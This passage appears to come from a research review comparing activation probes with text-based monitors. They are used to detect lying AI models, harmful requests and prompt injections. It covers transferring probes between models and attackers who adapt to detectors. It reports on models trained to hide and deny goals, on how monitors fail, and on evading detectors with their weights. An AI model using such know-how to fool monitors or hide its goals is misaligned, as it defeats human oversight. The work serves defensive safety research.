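The probe leads the untrained monitor by 0.23, but it leads the trained detector in the middle row by only 0.02, which is within the margin of error. Comparing the probe with the untrained monitor alone would therefore exaggerate the advantage of activations. The probe did have a small, reliable lead of about 0.04 when Raghav tested both trained detectors on scenarios absent from their training. The untrained monitor had no tuning, so a better prompt might also have narrowed its gap with the probe.

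Again, a high score didn't mean the probe had learned the intended distinction. When the agent had just looked up the secret, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures, whether or not the rules allowed them. It mostly predicted whether the agent would disclose something, and much less whether doing so would break a rule.

FIBS needs the same control, most obviously a text classifier trained on its labels. Neither Hollinsworth and colleagues nor anyone else discussed here has reported one, and none of these deception studies tested a classifier on frozen embeddings. Word counts should do badly on much of FIBS, because the same "Yes" can be honest or a lie depending on the earlier answer. A retrieval embedding of the whole conversation may also do badly, since it has to preserve whether the two answers agree. A fine-tuned language model could learn to compare them, so it would be the stronger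 test of whether activations matter.

### Identical denials

The hidden-goal experiments come closest to testing what the text can't reveal. In the simplest one, Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning of the two models described earlier, which both deny having a goal that only one has. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, although its training data contained only contextual falsehoods.

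The results were weaker across all eight models they tested, each with a different trained goal or habit to conceal. This time they compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of the other models' goals. The median AUROC was 0.91, and the median recall only 40% at a 2% false-positive rate.

A much simpler method did just as well. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This had a median AUROC of 0.91 and a median recall of 39%, without a trained probe or any access to the middle layers. Even when a model denies having a goal, the probabilities of its next answer can reveal the lie. The information was specific to the model, as supporters of probes had hoped, but an operator could get most of it from the model's output probabilities. An external encoder can't use this method because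 it has no way to query the protected model.

The weakest result, an AUROC of 0.63, came from a model trained to answer mathematics questions wrongly in English and to deny doing so. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the habit unless the conversation brings it up. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the transcript now contained a wrong answer that a text monitor could also have found.

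This reasoning risks being circular. If a probe's success is taken to show that it detects beliefs, and its failure to show that the model lacked the belief, no result could count against the probe. The researchers partly avoid this by using a second tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, which also did worst on this model. But both tools use the same activations. Cooney and colleagues raise the problem more generally, with evidence that some models trained to lie about a fact or goal may not hold the belief they supposedly contradict.

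Seven of the eight models came from the study by Cooney and colleagues, whose probes did poorly on them. On a similar comparison, the median AUROC was 0.75 for their best probe and 0.94 for the axial probe. The newer study used far more training data and a larger probe. Its simple linear probes reached 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer, so the larger probe accounts for roughly half or more of the improvement. When the axial probe scored 0.94, its input also still included the models' reasoning, which revealed the hidden goal.

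People auditing a model before release can also question it instead of using a probe. In tests on *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, tools that only converse with the model beat tools that use its activations, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The tools tested were general-purpose and did not include lie probes trained on FIBS.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that the model had not been trained to tell. They selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a note with a wrong answer key. Sometimes the model adopted the wrong answer and argued for it without mentioning the key. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe separated these answers from honest ones almost perfectly, but so did the model's own "Yes" and "No" probabilities.

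The probes beat those probabilities more clearly on politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China often repeat official falsehoods. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, while the output probabilities scored 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models. But the labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the answers from their text, and the researchers excluded the 81% to 92% of answers that Haiku didn't rate as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. An operator could therefore catch the clear cases without a probe by using a different model, one that doesn't share the censorship, to check the text.

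## Harmful requests: probes against the words of the prompt

The text of a conversation mostly determines whether a request counts as harmful, so an external classifier with access to the same conversation and the policy should do well. Fomin takes the same view of the probes in *When Benchmarks Lie*, which use the model only to extract features from the prompt.

Harmful requests usually contain alarming words and ordinary requests usually don't, so even a keyword list can separate most examples. Harmless requests that sound harmful are a better test of whether a detector recognizes harmful intent. "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, and a detector that treats it like "How can I kill a person?" is relying on vocabulary.

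### The n-gram critique

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious requests mostly learn surface patterns. They trained probes on seven models, using one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless prompts for each probe. On new prompts from the same two sets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences (n-grams), scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

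That near-tie means word counts can solve these datasets, but the probes could have solved them another way. Two further experiments are better evidence that the probes respond to wording. In the first, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each prompt and kept the structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded them, the share fell to 0% to 17% in the cases reported, so the phrasing had been setting off the probes. In the second, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection that includes the Python question.

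Probes trained on one harmful dataset also missed most of another, catching between 0% and 31% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. These misses can't be explained only by a shift in scores, which can lower detection at a fixed threshold even if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged a smaller share of HarmBench (16.5%) than of Dolly, a set of ordinary requests (20.8%). Its harmful training examples were mostly questions and its harmless ones mostly commands, so it may have learned to flag questions.

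*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in probes for 55 categories of harm, each trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones. Their average accuracy fell from about 0.90 to between 0.60 and 0.65 on new datasets. The words that scored highest on the weapons probe included "the" and "Halifax".

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they don't report the models' answers on the altered prompts or on XSTest, where vocabulary and meaning conflict.

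### Probes on XSTest and OR-Bench

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts use the same alarming words, making keywords less useful for telling them apart. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by the kind of wording they share, then tested on each group after training on the other seven. The probes used activations from four base models, and the text classifiers used counts of words, word pairs or short sequences of characters.

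Tsatsos then trained the detectors on all 450 prompts and tested them on 655 harmful prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful, all from OR-Bench, which has different authors. The last two columns give the share of each group that the probes flagged at their default threshold.

| Detector | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmful flagged | Harmless but alarming flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
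| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

The probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by only 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions and separated these from the harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998, so they would have looked nearly perfect in a test that used only ordinary instructions as its harmless cases.

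Tsatsos also found that a threshold catching 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts.

The probes' lead on XSTest is evidence that they use more than word counts, but it doesn't show that this requires activations from the protected model. A text classifier trained on a few hundred prompts can't learn that a Python process isn't alive unless a training prompt makes that clear. A frozen text encoder might have learned this during its own training, but Tsatsos didn't test one.

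### The same probes on successor models

Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model. DeepSeek made the distilled model by training the base model on examples curated with its larger reasoning model, R1.

The ranking held up. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 for the distilled models and between −0.006 and +0.027 for the chat models. On OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Small losses remain possible on XSTest because its prompts form only eight groups. The confidence intervals extend to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that they are too narrow.

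This is surprising because the activations had changed considerably. Tsatsos calculated a "safety direction" for each model, from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. Distillation rotated it by 30 to 35 degrees, and chat training by 17 to 34 degrees. Distillation also rotated directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, by similar amounts.

A simple calculation shows why such a rotation might do little damage. Let $d'$ be the distance between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

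$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both classes form equally wide, round clouds of activations, rotating the safety direction away from the probe by an angle $\theta$ multiplies $d'$ by $\cos\theta$. A rotation of 30 degrees keeps 87% of the separation, which lowers an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90.

On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the predicted 82% to 86%. This may be because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

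The false alarm rate was less stable. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. An operator could reuse such a probe after a similar model update, but would need to check its threshold.

### Recognising the dataset

Fomin used a broader check for surface patterns, leave-one-dataset-out testing, which holds out a whole dataset. Fomin's collection has about 105,000 attacks, harmful requests and harmless texts.

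Across four models, AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.829 and 0.920 on unseen datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one collection of jailbreaks and injections, but by only about one point on SafeGuard. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after training on HarmBench, but only 43% of those in HarmBench after training on AdvBench. The random forest on Snowflake embeddings also missed most of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat.

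A classifier can learn which dataset a prompt came from because each dataset has its own style. Suppose every harmful training prompt is a command and every harmless one is a question. The rule "flag commands" would make no mistakes in training, but it would also flag "Write a poem about spring". In Fomin's collection, six datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless texts, so a classifier could label a text from any of these correctly by recognizing its dataset. A separate classifier trained on Llama's activations identified the source dataset with 89% accuracy.

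Removing this information is difficult. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Detection improved by 21 points on one injection dataset and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that the same directions also help recognise attacks. Fomin tried six other standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Deleting features that seemed to be shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, so Fomin doesn't claim that those features caused the drop.

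Fomin also compared the probe on Llama-3.1-8B with three text monitors. The probe's figures come from datasets it was not trained on and use the stricter of two thresholds.

| Share flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | Probe on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
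| Injections in emails, code and tables | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Harmless texts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The probe did best on injections, but Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise harmful content, was far better on harmful requests. The Llama model that Fomin probed was also far better than the probe on these requests when asked for a verdict, so it could evidently recognise many that the probe missed. Fomin writes that asking the model was worse than probing it in every category, but the figures for harmful requests contradict this.

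### Asking the model before probing it

One way to use more of the model's understanding is to probe its activations at the end of an instruction to classify the input. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added such an instruction after the user's prompt. They reverted the model's stored state after reading the activations, so the reply to the user didn't change.

On unseen datasets, the instruction raised average AUROC by 0.038 for a Llama model, 0.032 for a Gemma model, and only 0.006 for a Qwen model whose probe was already close to perfect. Llama's AUROC on HarmBench rose from about 0.81 to 0.91. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked almost as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

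David and Fomin take this as a partial answer to Wang and colleagues, because the gain doesn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction. But the user's prompt still contains alarming words, and the instruction may simply make them easier for the probe to detect. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe recognises harmfulness.

### Frozen embeddings and planned refusals

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared activation probes on 15 models with classifiers on frozen sentence embeddings, all trained on the same examples. The injection and deception studies lacked this comparison. The test prompts were rewritten requests, some with persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrappers.

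Linear probes and small neural networks that read the model's activations at the last token of the user's request did about as well as the embedding classifiers. The embeddings came from a small MPNet encoder, so matching the probes didn't require an especially strong embedding model. Latent Guard, an earlier detector that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, ranked prompts by harmfulness less accurately than word counts did in every model.

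Activations just before the reply were more useful. With the threshold set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, they identified 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. However, these activations can also represent the model's plan to refuse.

To separate the plan from a judgement of the request, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_A$ be the AUROC of model A's score for predicting A's refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_B$ the same for model B. They calculate

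$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1$$

If the score depends only on the prompt, it ranks the prompts the same way for both models. On these prompts A refuses exactly when B answers, so a ranking that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 predicts B's with 0.3, and $\Pi$ is zero. A positive $\Pi$ means that each model's score follows that model's own decisions. In this and two related tests, the score at the end of the request was largely independent of the model's decision, while the score just before the reply followed it.

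Some of the gain from 32% to 44% also came from replies that hedged or refused in words the researchers' keyword search missed. An operator could find those by reading the replies more carefully. A probe that tracks what the model is about to do is a weak safeguard against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets the model to comply also lowers the probe's score.

The same effect may explain part of Fomin's results. Moving the Llama probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the reply raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%.

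### When a guard model is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested whether the n-gram critique also applies to probes that detect when a guard model's verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. They trained separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts on the activations of three guard models. If a probe's output indicated that a verdict was probably wrong, the system reversed it.

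Across three guard models and two datasets, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the guards had passed, while classifiers using word and character counts caught 7% to 56%. The smallest gap between the two methods was 21.6 percentage points.

Sandoval and Topcu say their study doesn't retest Wang and colleagues' result on harmful prompts. It also doesn't show that activations have an advantage over every external text monitor. When a guard has called an exchange safe, it is wrong if the policy counts the exchange as unsafe, and the text largely determines that. The reference labels also came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, that judged the text. The study therefore shows that word counts are too simple for these cases, but a better text monitor might match the probes.

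### Separating intent from vocabulary

Some tests make vocabulary less useful for telling the classes apart. Lee and Kondor withheld distinctive keywords from training and, in a separate test, matched the vocabulary of the two classes. Word-count classifiers did substantially worse in both tests. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Schwarz in which the AUROC of activation probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmful and harmless prompts were about the same topic.

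A more decisive test would vary wording and intent separately:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | How can I kill a person? | How can I kill a Python process? |
| Ordinary words | How can I make sure my uncle never wakes up? | How can I make sure my uncle never misses his train? |

The key test is whether a detector scores harmful requests in ordinary words above harmless requests in alarming words. Its AUROC would be close to 1 if it recognised intent, but 0 if it responded only to alarming words, because it would rank every pair the wrong way round. XSTest and OR-Bench mainly test for false alarms on alarming words, so they provide little evidence about how well a detector catches harmful requests in ordinary words.

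The same people should write all four kinds of prompt in the same style, so that a detector can't infer the label from phrasing or source. The test prompts should use alarming words and topics that don't appear in the training data. Every detector should also train on matched negatives, as in Kale and Vishwanath's work on injections.

The comparison should cover the same kinds of detector as the test proposed for injections. If the probe on the protected model's own activations did best, the researchers would also have to check that it wasn't just predicting whether the model would refuse.

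## Moving a detector to another model

An operator who replaces the protected model can keep an external-embedding classifier unchanged, because the encoder gives a text the same vector regardless of which model is protected. The operator can't do the same with a probe, because its weights apply to specific positions in the old model's vectors, and the hundredth number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the hundredth number in another's.

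*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested swapping probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one can run on the other's activations. On trivia questions, probes typically had an AUROC of about 0.97 on the model they were trained on, but averaged 0.48 when swapped. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared the weights of probes on four model families and found cosine similarities below 0.02, about what random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give.

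The embedding classifier keeps this advantage only if the text alone determines the label. Model-dependent labels can change substantially between models. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 questions and measured how much the models agreed on which ones they couldn't answer. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.56 to 0.65. A classifier trained on one model's results would make errors on another model where the two disagree. If it screens replies, the new model's writing style may also differ from the one it was trained on.

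When labels depend only on the text, the probe's builder can also reuse the old labelled texts by running them through the new model and training a new probe. Methods that move a probe without retraining matter most when the builder no longer has the data, can't share it, or needs labels that depend on the model. Within one model lineage, the old probe may work without retraining, as Tsatsos found for distilled and chat versions of a base model, although its threshold may need resetting.

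### A linear map between two models

Suppose a builder has a probe on model A, with weights $w$ and constant $c$, and wants to use it on model B. The builder runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and fits a linear map that predicts A's vector from B's:

$$h_A \approx M h_B + b$$

Substituting this into the probe's score gives

$$w \cdot h_A + c \;\approx\; w \cdot (M h_B + b) + c \;=\; (M^{\top} w) \cdot h_B + w \cdot b + c$$

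The probe for B therefore has weights $M^{\top} w$ and constant $c + w \cdot b$. Leaving out $w \cdot b$ would shift every score by the same amount, so the AUROC wouldn't change, but the threshold would be wrong.

The toy probe from earlier has weights $w = (1, -0.8)$. Suppose B stores the same information as A in a different order and on a different scale, so that A's first number is twice B's second number plus 1, and A's second number is B's first. Then $M^{\top} w = (-0.8, 2)$ and $w \cdot b = 1$. With $c = 0$, the new probe gives a text with $h_B = (3, 1)$ a score of $-2.4 + 2 + 1 = 0.6$. The old probe gives the same score on A's vector for that text, $(3, 3)$. Applying the old weights directly to B's vector would give 2.2.

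Sadeghi and Becker tested this rule on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, fitting the maps on 12,800 sentences and half-sentences from Wikipedia. The transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. This measure understates the loss when the original AUROC is close to 1. For example, a fall from 0.97 to 0.90 keeps 85% of the AUROC above chance but only 68% of the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. Measured by that distance, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79%.

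The maps were fairly rough. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target vectors on new Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the probes. Fitting the map on unlabelled text from the application would probably work better.

Lee and Kondor map only the directions that a set of probes uses. They trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B and moved them to other models, again without labels from the target model. The table gives the AUROC for five of the properties.

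| Property | Original model | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Random-initialisation control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Detectors performed almost as well when moved to a smaller model of the same family. When moved to Mistral, the sentiment detector still performed almost as well but the jailbreak detector failed, so successfully moving a detector for one property doesn't guarantee success for another.

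A map limited to these directions discards the rest of the vector, which hurts any probe that wasn't in the original set. With a set of eight probes, a separate probe for privacy violations scored 0.677 on Mistral, against 0.929 with a map of the whole vector. Lee and Kondor see an advantage in the limited map, because the builder can calculate in advance, without labels, how much of a new probe's direction lies within the mapped ones. The privacy probe's share was 1.4%, low enough to serve as a warning. The full map gives no such warning, but it produced the better detector for all three held-out properties. An operator who rejected the privacy probe because of the warning would therefore have lost a detector that worked well with the full map.

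### Relative representations

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They describe each text by its angles to a shared set of reference texts, called anchors:

1. Choose anchors from the training texts (300 for trivia and mathematics, 600 for safety) and run them through both models.
2. For each model, join the vectors from all layers end to end into one long vector $g$.
3. When a new text arrives, build its long vector in the same way and measure its angle to each anchor's.
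4. List the angles in a fixed order, so that the $i$th number always refers to the $i$th anchor.
5. Train the probe on model A's lists and apply it unchanged to model B's.

For a text $x$ and anchor $a_i$, the number in position $i$ is

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}\right)$$

If a text has the vector $(1,0)$ and two anchors have $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, the angles between the text and the anchors are 45 and 90 degrees. A second model might rotate all three vectors and make them ten times longer, but the angles would be the same. If it stretched one axis more than the other, the 45-degree angle would change, although a linear map could still correct for the stretching. Relative representations therefore work only if the models match more closely than a linear map requires, but nothing has to be fitted to the pair. Joining all the layers also means the builder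 doesn't have to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another.

The next table shows the results when Bakker and Louizos moved such probes between models. "Own" is the result of a probe trained on the target model's angle lists. "Average" is the mean result of probes from the other models. "Chosen" is the result of the source probe that had worked best on the other source models, which can be selected without labels from the target.

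| Task | Own | Average | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, ToxicChat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Solution will be correct, MATH | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep, on average, at least 85% of the AUROC above chance for each kind of task, using the chosen source. The figure is lower on some individual datasets, at 81% for BeaverTails and 59% for TruthfulQA with two options.

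The TruthfulQA loss came mostly from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, slightly worse than guessing, although a probe trained on its own activations still worked well. Transferred probes also did poorly on GPT-OSS-20B on MATH, scoring about 0.53, compared with about 0.79 for a probe trained on its own activations. In both cases the target's activations contained a signal that the transferred probes couldn't detect.

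Probes tended not to transfer to models that answered badly. GPT-OSS did well on trivia, and trivia probes transferred to it without trouble. Probes trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe, but probes trained on the larger model scored only 0.505 on the smaller one. This is somewhat reassuring for an operator moving to a larger model in the same family, although a model's accuracy doesn't fully predict whether probes will transfer to it.

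For safety, the losses are larger at a fixed false-positive rate. At a 10% rate, a target model's own probe detected 82% of unsafe BeaverTails replies, while the chosen transferred probe detected 64%. On ToxicChat, recall fell from 66% to 53%. Most operators would need a false-positive rate far below 10%, where the gap could be even wider.

*Rift* (2026) tried a similar method on deception, using 48 anchors and three small models from different families. The lies were false answers requested by role-play prompts. Probes transferred between families with an average AUROC of 0.933, but the prompts that requested lies were longer than the honest ones. After padding made the lengths equal, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still scored 0.87 to 0.90, while transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so it remains unclear whether the probes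 had relied on prompt length. Every lie also followed an instruction to lie, and this design produced misleading results for several of the deception probes described earlier.

### Convergence between models

The transfer results suggest that separately trained models often arrange the same information in related ways. One explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike and approach a shared statistical picture of the world, even if the models differ in architecture and training data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

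Much of this evidence comes from counting shared neighbours. A researcher might list the ten texts nearest to each text in one model, do the same in another, and count how many appear on both lists. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities between texts.

The main challenge comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which points out that similarity scores can rise simply because the models are larger or because the researcher has searched many layers for a good match. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for these effects with randomly shuffled data removed most of the upward trend in overall similarity, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. Models increasingly agreed on which texts are close together, but not on how close. Shi, Han and colleagues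 (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best score over all layers can itself remove the trend, and they regard overall convergence as an open question.

Similarity scores can be high even without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reported a higher CKA for models with random weights (0.864) than for trained models (0.612), presumably because the random models shared an architecture. In Lee and Kondor's probe-transfer test, the random-initialisation control was close to chance for four of the five properties. Moving a probe is therefore a more demanding test than a similarity score, and more relevant to detectors.

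*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters say which differences between representations don't count. If all distances have to agree, models of different sizes will hardly ever match. But two models can match almost trivially on a small sample if any linear map is allowed. With 4,096 numbers per vector and 1,000 texts, a linear map will usually fit perfectly whatever the second model computes. The probe transfer results avoid this problem because the builder fits the map on one set of texts and tests the probe on another.

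The hypothesis has limited theoretical support. Lee and Kondor's theorem about final layers has an approximate version for models whose outputs are only similar, but models from different families often give different outputs.

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict one model's activations at every layer from another's, for 42 ordered pairs of models. On new prompts, the predicted vector was closer to that prompt's real vector than to any other prompt's 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 69% to 76% when each layer was paired with the one at the same relative depth. Early layers mostly corresponded to early layers and late to late, but each target layer was predicted from a range of source layers, and the best mixture depended on the prompt. Pairs that included a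 Gemma model matched less well.

Even with this better alignment, probes for hallucinated answers had an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.69 on activations mapped from another model. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) also found weak agreement across families. It scored attention heads in Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on how well each head tracks truthfulness in context, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.10. Rotating one model's probe weights to match the other's raised the correlation to 0.31, still lower than between models in the same family.

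A detector may not need a close match between models. In one of their safety tests, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to pair the anchors across models using only the distances between them. They paired 21% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes that used these mostly wrong pairings still kept over 90% of their original AUROC. The probes seem to depend on the broad arrangement of topics, which models share more reliably than fine detail.

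### Reading a vector and using it

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M, two small research models of the same family. The mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. The researchers then inserted them into the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

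Without intervention, the larger model included the right answer in 8.8% of its replies. Replacing its vectors with the mapped ones reduced this to 0.3%, and correcting their length raised it only to 0.8%. Vectors mapped from the wrong question did about as badly, at 0.6%. Putting the model's own vectors back in the same way changed nothing, so the insertion procedure didn't cause the drop. Adding a small amount of the mapped vector to the original had no clear effect.

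The lack of any improvement is weak evidence, because the larger model already had the whole question and the smaller one may have had nothing useful to add. Giving the larger model the smaller one's written notes didn't help either. The damage from replacement is more informative. Even at a cosine of 0.97, the error perpendicular to the vector is 24% of the vector's length, and the rest of the network has to compute with that error. A probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so errors perpendicular to its weights don't affect the score.

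Sadeghi and Becker found a similar but smaller gap. Steering directions moved between models kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept less than the probes did. The Pythia result therefore shows that two vectors with a high cosine similarity may not be interchangeable, but it doesn't show that moving a probe will fail.

### Transfer and private information

A probe transferred to a new model still takes that model's activations as input. If it works, the two models represent the property in compatible ways, but the new model's activations may contain information that the old model's don't.

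In one test, Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict which option a model was about to choose. With a selected source model, the transferred probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The models didn't all choose the same options. On two-option TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B was right 56% of the time, while the six models averaged 69%. A probe reading another model's activations couldn't have predicted all of these choices so well, because those activations contain no record of what the target was about to choose. The models encode their choices in a similar way, even when the choices differ.

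To test whether a signal is private to a model, a researcher has to replace both the probe and the activations by running a different model on the same text. If the second model's activations work equally well, the signal wasn't private. Dong and colleagues found this when they ran Qwen3-8B on other models' sessions to detect whether an injection was present.

It also lets operators keep the old model and its probe running to score the new model's inputs and replies, when the text alone determines the label. Any given text then gets exactly the same score as before, and there is no map to fit. This requires compute for a second language model. An external-embedding classifier offers the same stability with less compute, provided it is accurate enough. Bakker and Louizos didn't compare their transferred probes with either option.

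Transferring a detector is more useful when the label depends on the model and new labels are scarce. The evidence for transfer in this case is encouraging but limited. Sadeghi and Becker's probes for questions a model can't answer kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC, and the MATH probes did well on most target models. Some of this success may come from questions that are hard for every model, which is why Ashuach and colleagues tested on questions where models disagreed. None of these studies transferred a probe that predicts whether a model will obey an injection.

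The safest way to catch a failed transfer is to test the detector on a small labelled sample from the new model. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to expose a failure like the one on GPT-OSS. If only a few labels are available, testing may also be a better use of them than retraining. For toxicity and sentiment, Lee and Kondor's transferred probes matched or beat new probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model.

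## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Almost none of the scores so far come from attacks designed to evade the detector being tested. Real attackers can try again after a failure, and some can study the detector first. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer used knowledge of the detector.

### What an attacker can know

An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can still adapt to the protected model. Gupta and Tembey strengthened their attacks this way, using only the model's behaviour. A better-informed attacker sees the detector's verdicts or scores and can keep trying until an attack passes. A fully informed attacker has the detector's weights and can search them for weaknesses on a private computer, where the operator can't observe the attempts.

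In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who knows how the operator built the detector but doesn't have the exact version in use. The attacker therefore practises on a substitute detector.

How much an attacker can know about a detector depends on the operator's choices as well as the type of detector. Anyone can download a popular encoder, so if a classifier is built on one, only the classifier's own small set of weights is secret. A probe on a closed model is harder to copy because outsiders can't compute the activations. If the protected model has open weights, an attacker can train a similar probe.

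Knowing more about a detector can make an attack on it much more effective. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested a text classifier that judges whether a jailbreak has worked. An attack guided only by the classifier's scores reversed 1 of 15 verdicts, while an attack that used its weights reversed 21 of 30. The attack that used the weights ran only a short search, so the paper treats its 70% success rate as a lower bound.

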